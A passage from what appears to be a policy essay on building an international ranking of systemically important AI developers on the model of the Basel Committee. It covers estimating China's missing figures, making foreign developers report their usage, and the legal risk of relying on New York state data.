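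The committee could fix part of the problem by estimating what is missing, as supervisors do for banks that don't report. A rough estimate would be enough, because any figure for China's activity between 12 and 30 units would give the American developer a score between 818 and 978 and correctly keep it off the list. Leaving China out treats its activity as zero, which is almost certainly a worse estimate.

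Other countries could also collect some of the missing figures. The Federal Reserve makes large foreign banks report on their American business, and the EU could similarly make a Chinese developer report how many Europeans use its models. Hospitals and banks in any country could report whether they depend on a Chinese model. None of this would show how much a Chinese developer uses its models internally, so the indicator for internal use should carry a clear warning or be left blank for China.

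Supervisors and central bankers from ten rich countries agreed to set up the Basel Committee in 1974, according to Knaack, and China joined only in 2009. A committee for AI could also begin without China and leave membership open to it, although waiting 35 years would make little sense in an industry that changes this fast.

An international ranking would need American data, but it might manage without the federal government for a while. American states regulate insurance, and their supervisors take part in the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, so there is a precedent for state officials working in an international body. New York could supply figures for the developers on its register if state law allowed it. The federal government could object that foreign relations are a federal matter, and it has already announced a task force to challenge state AI laws. A ranking that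 relied on New York alone could therefore lose most of its data in a single court case.
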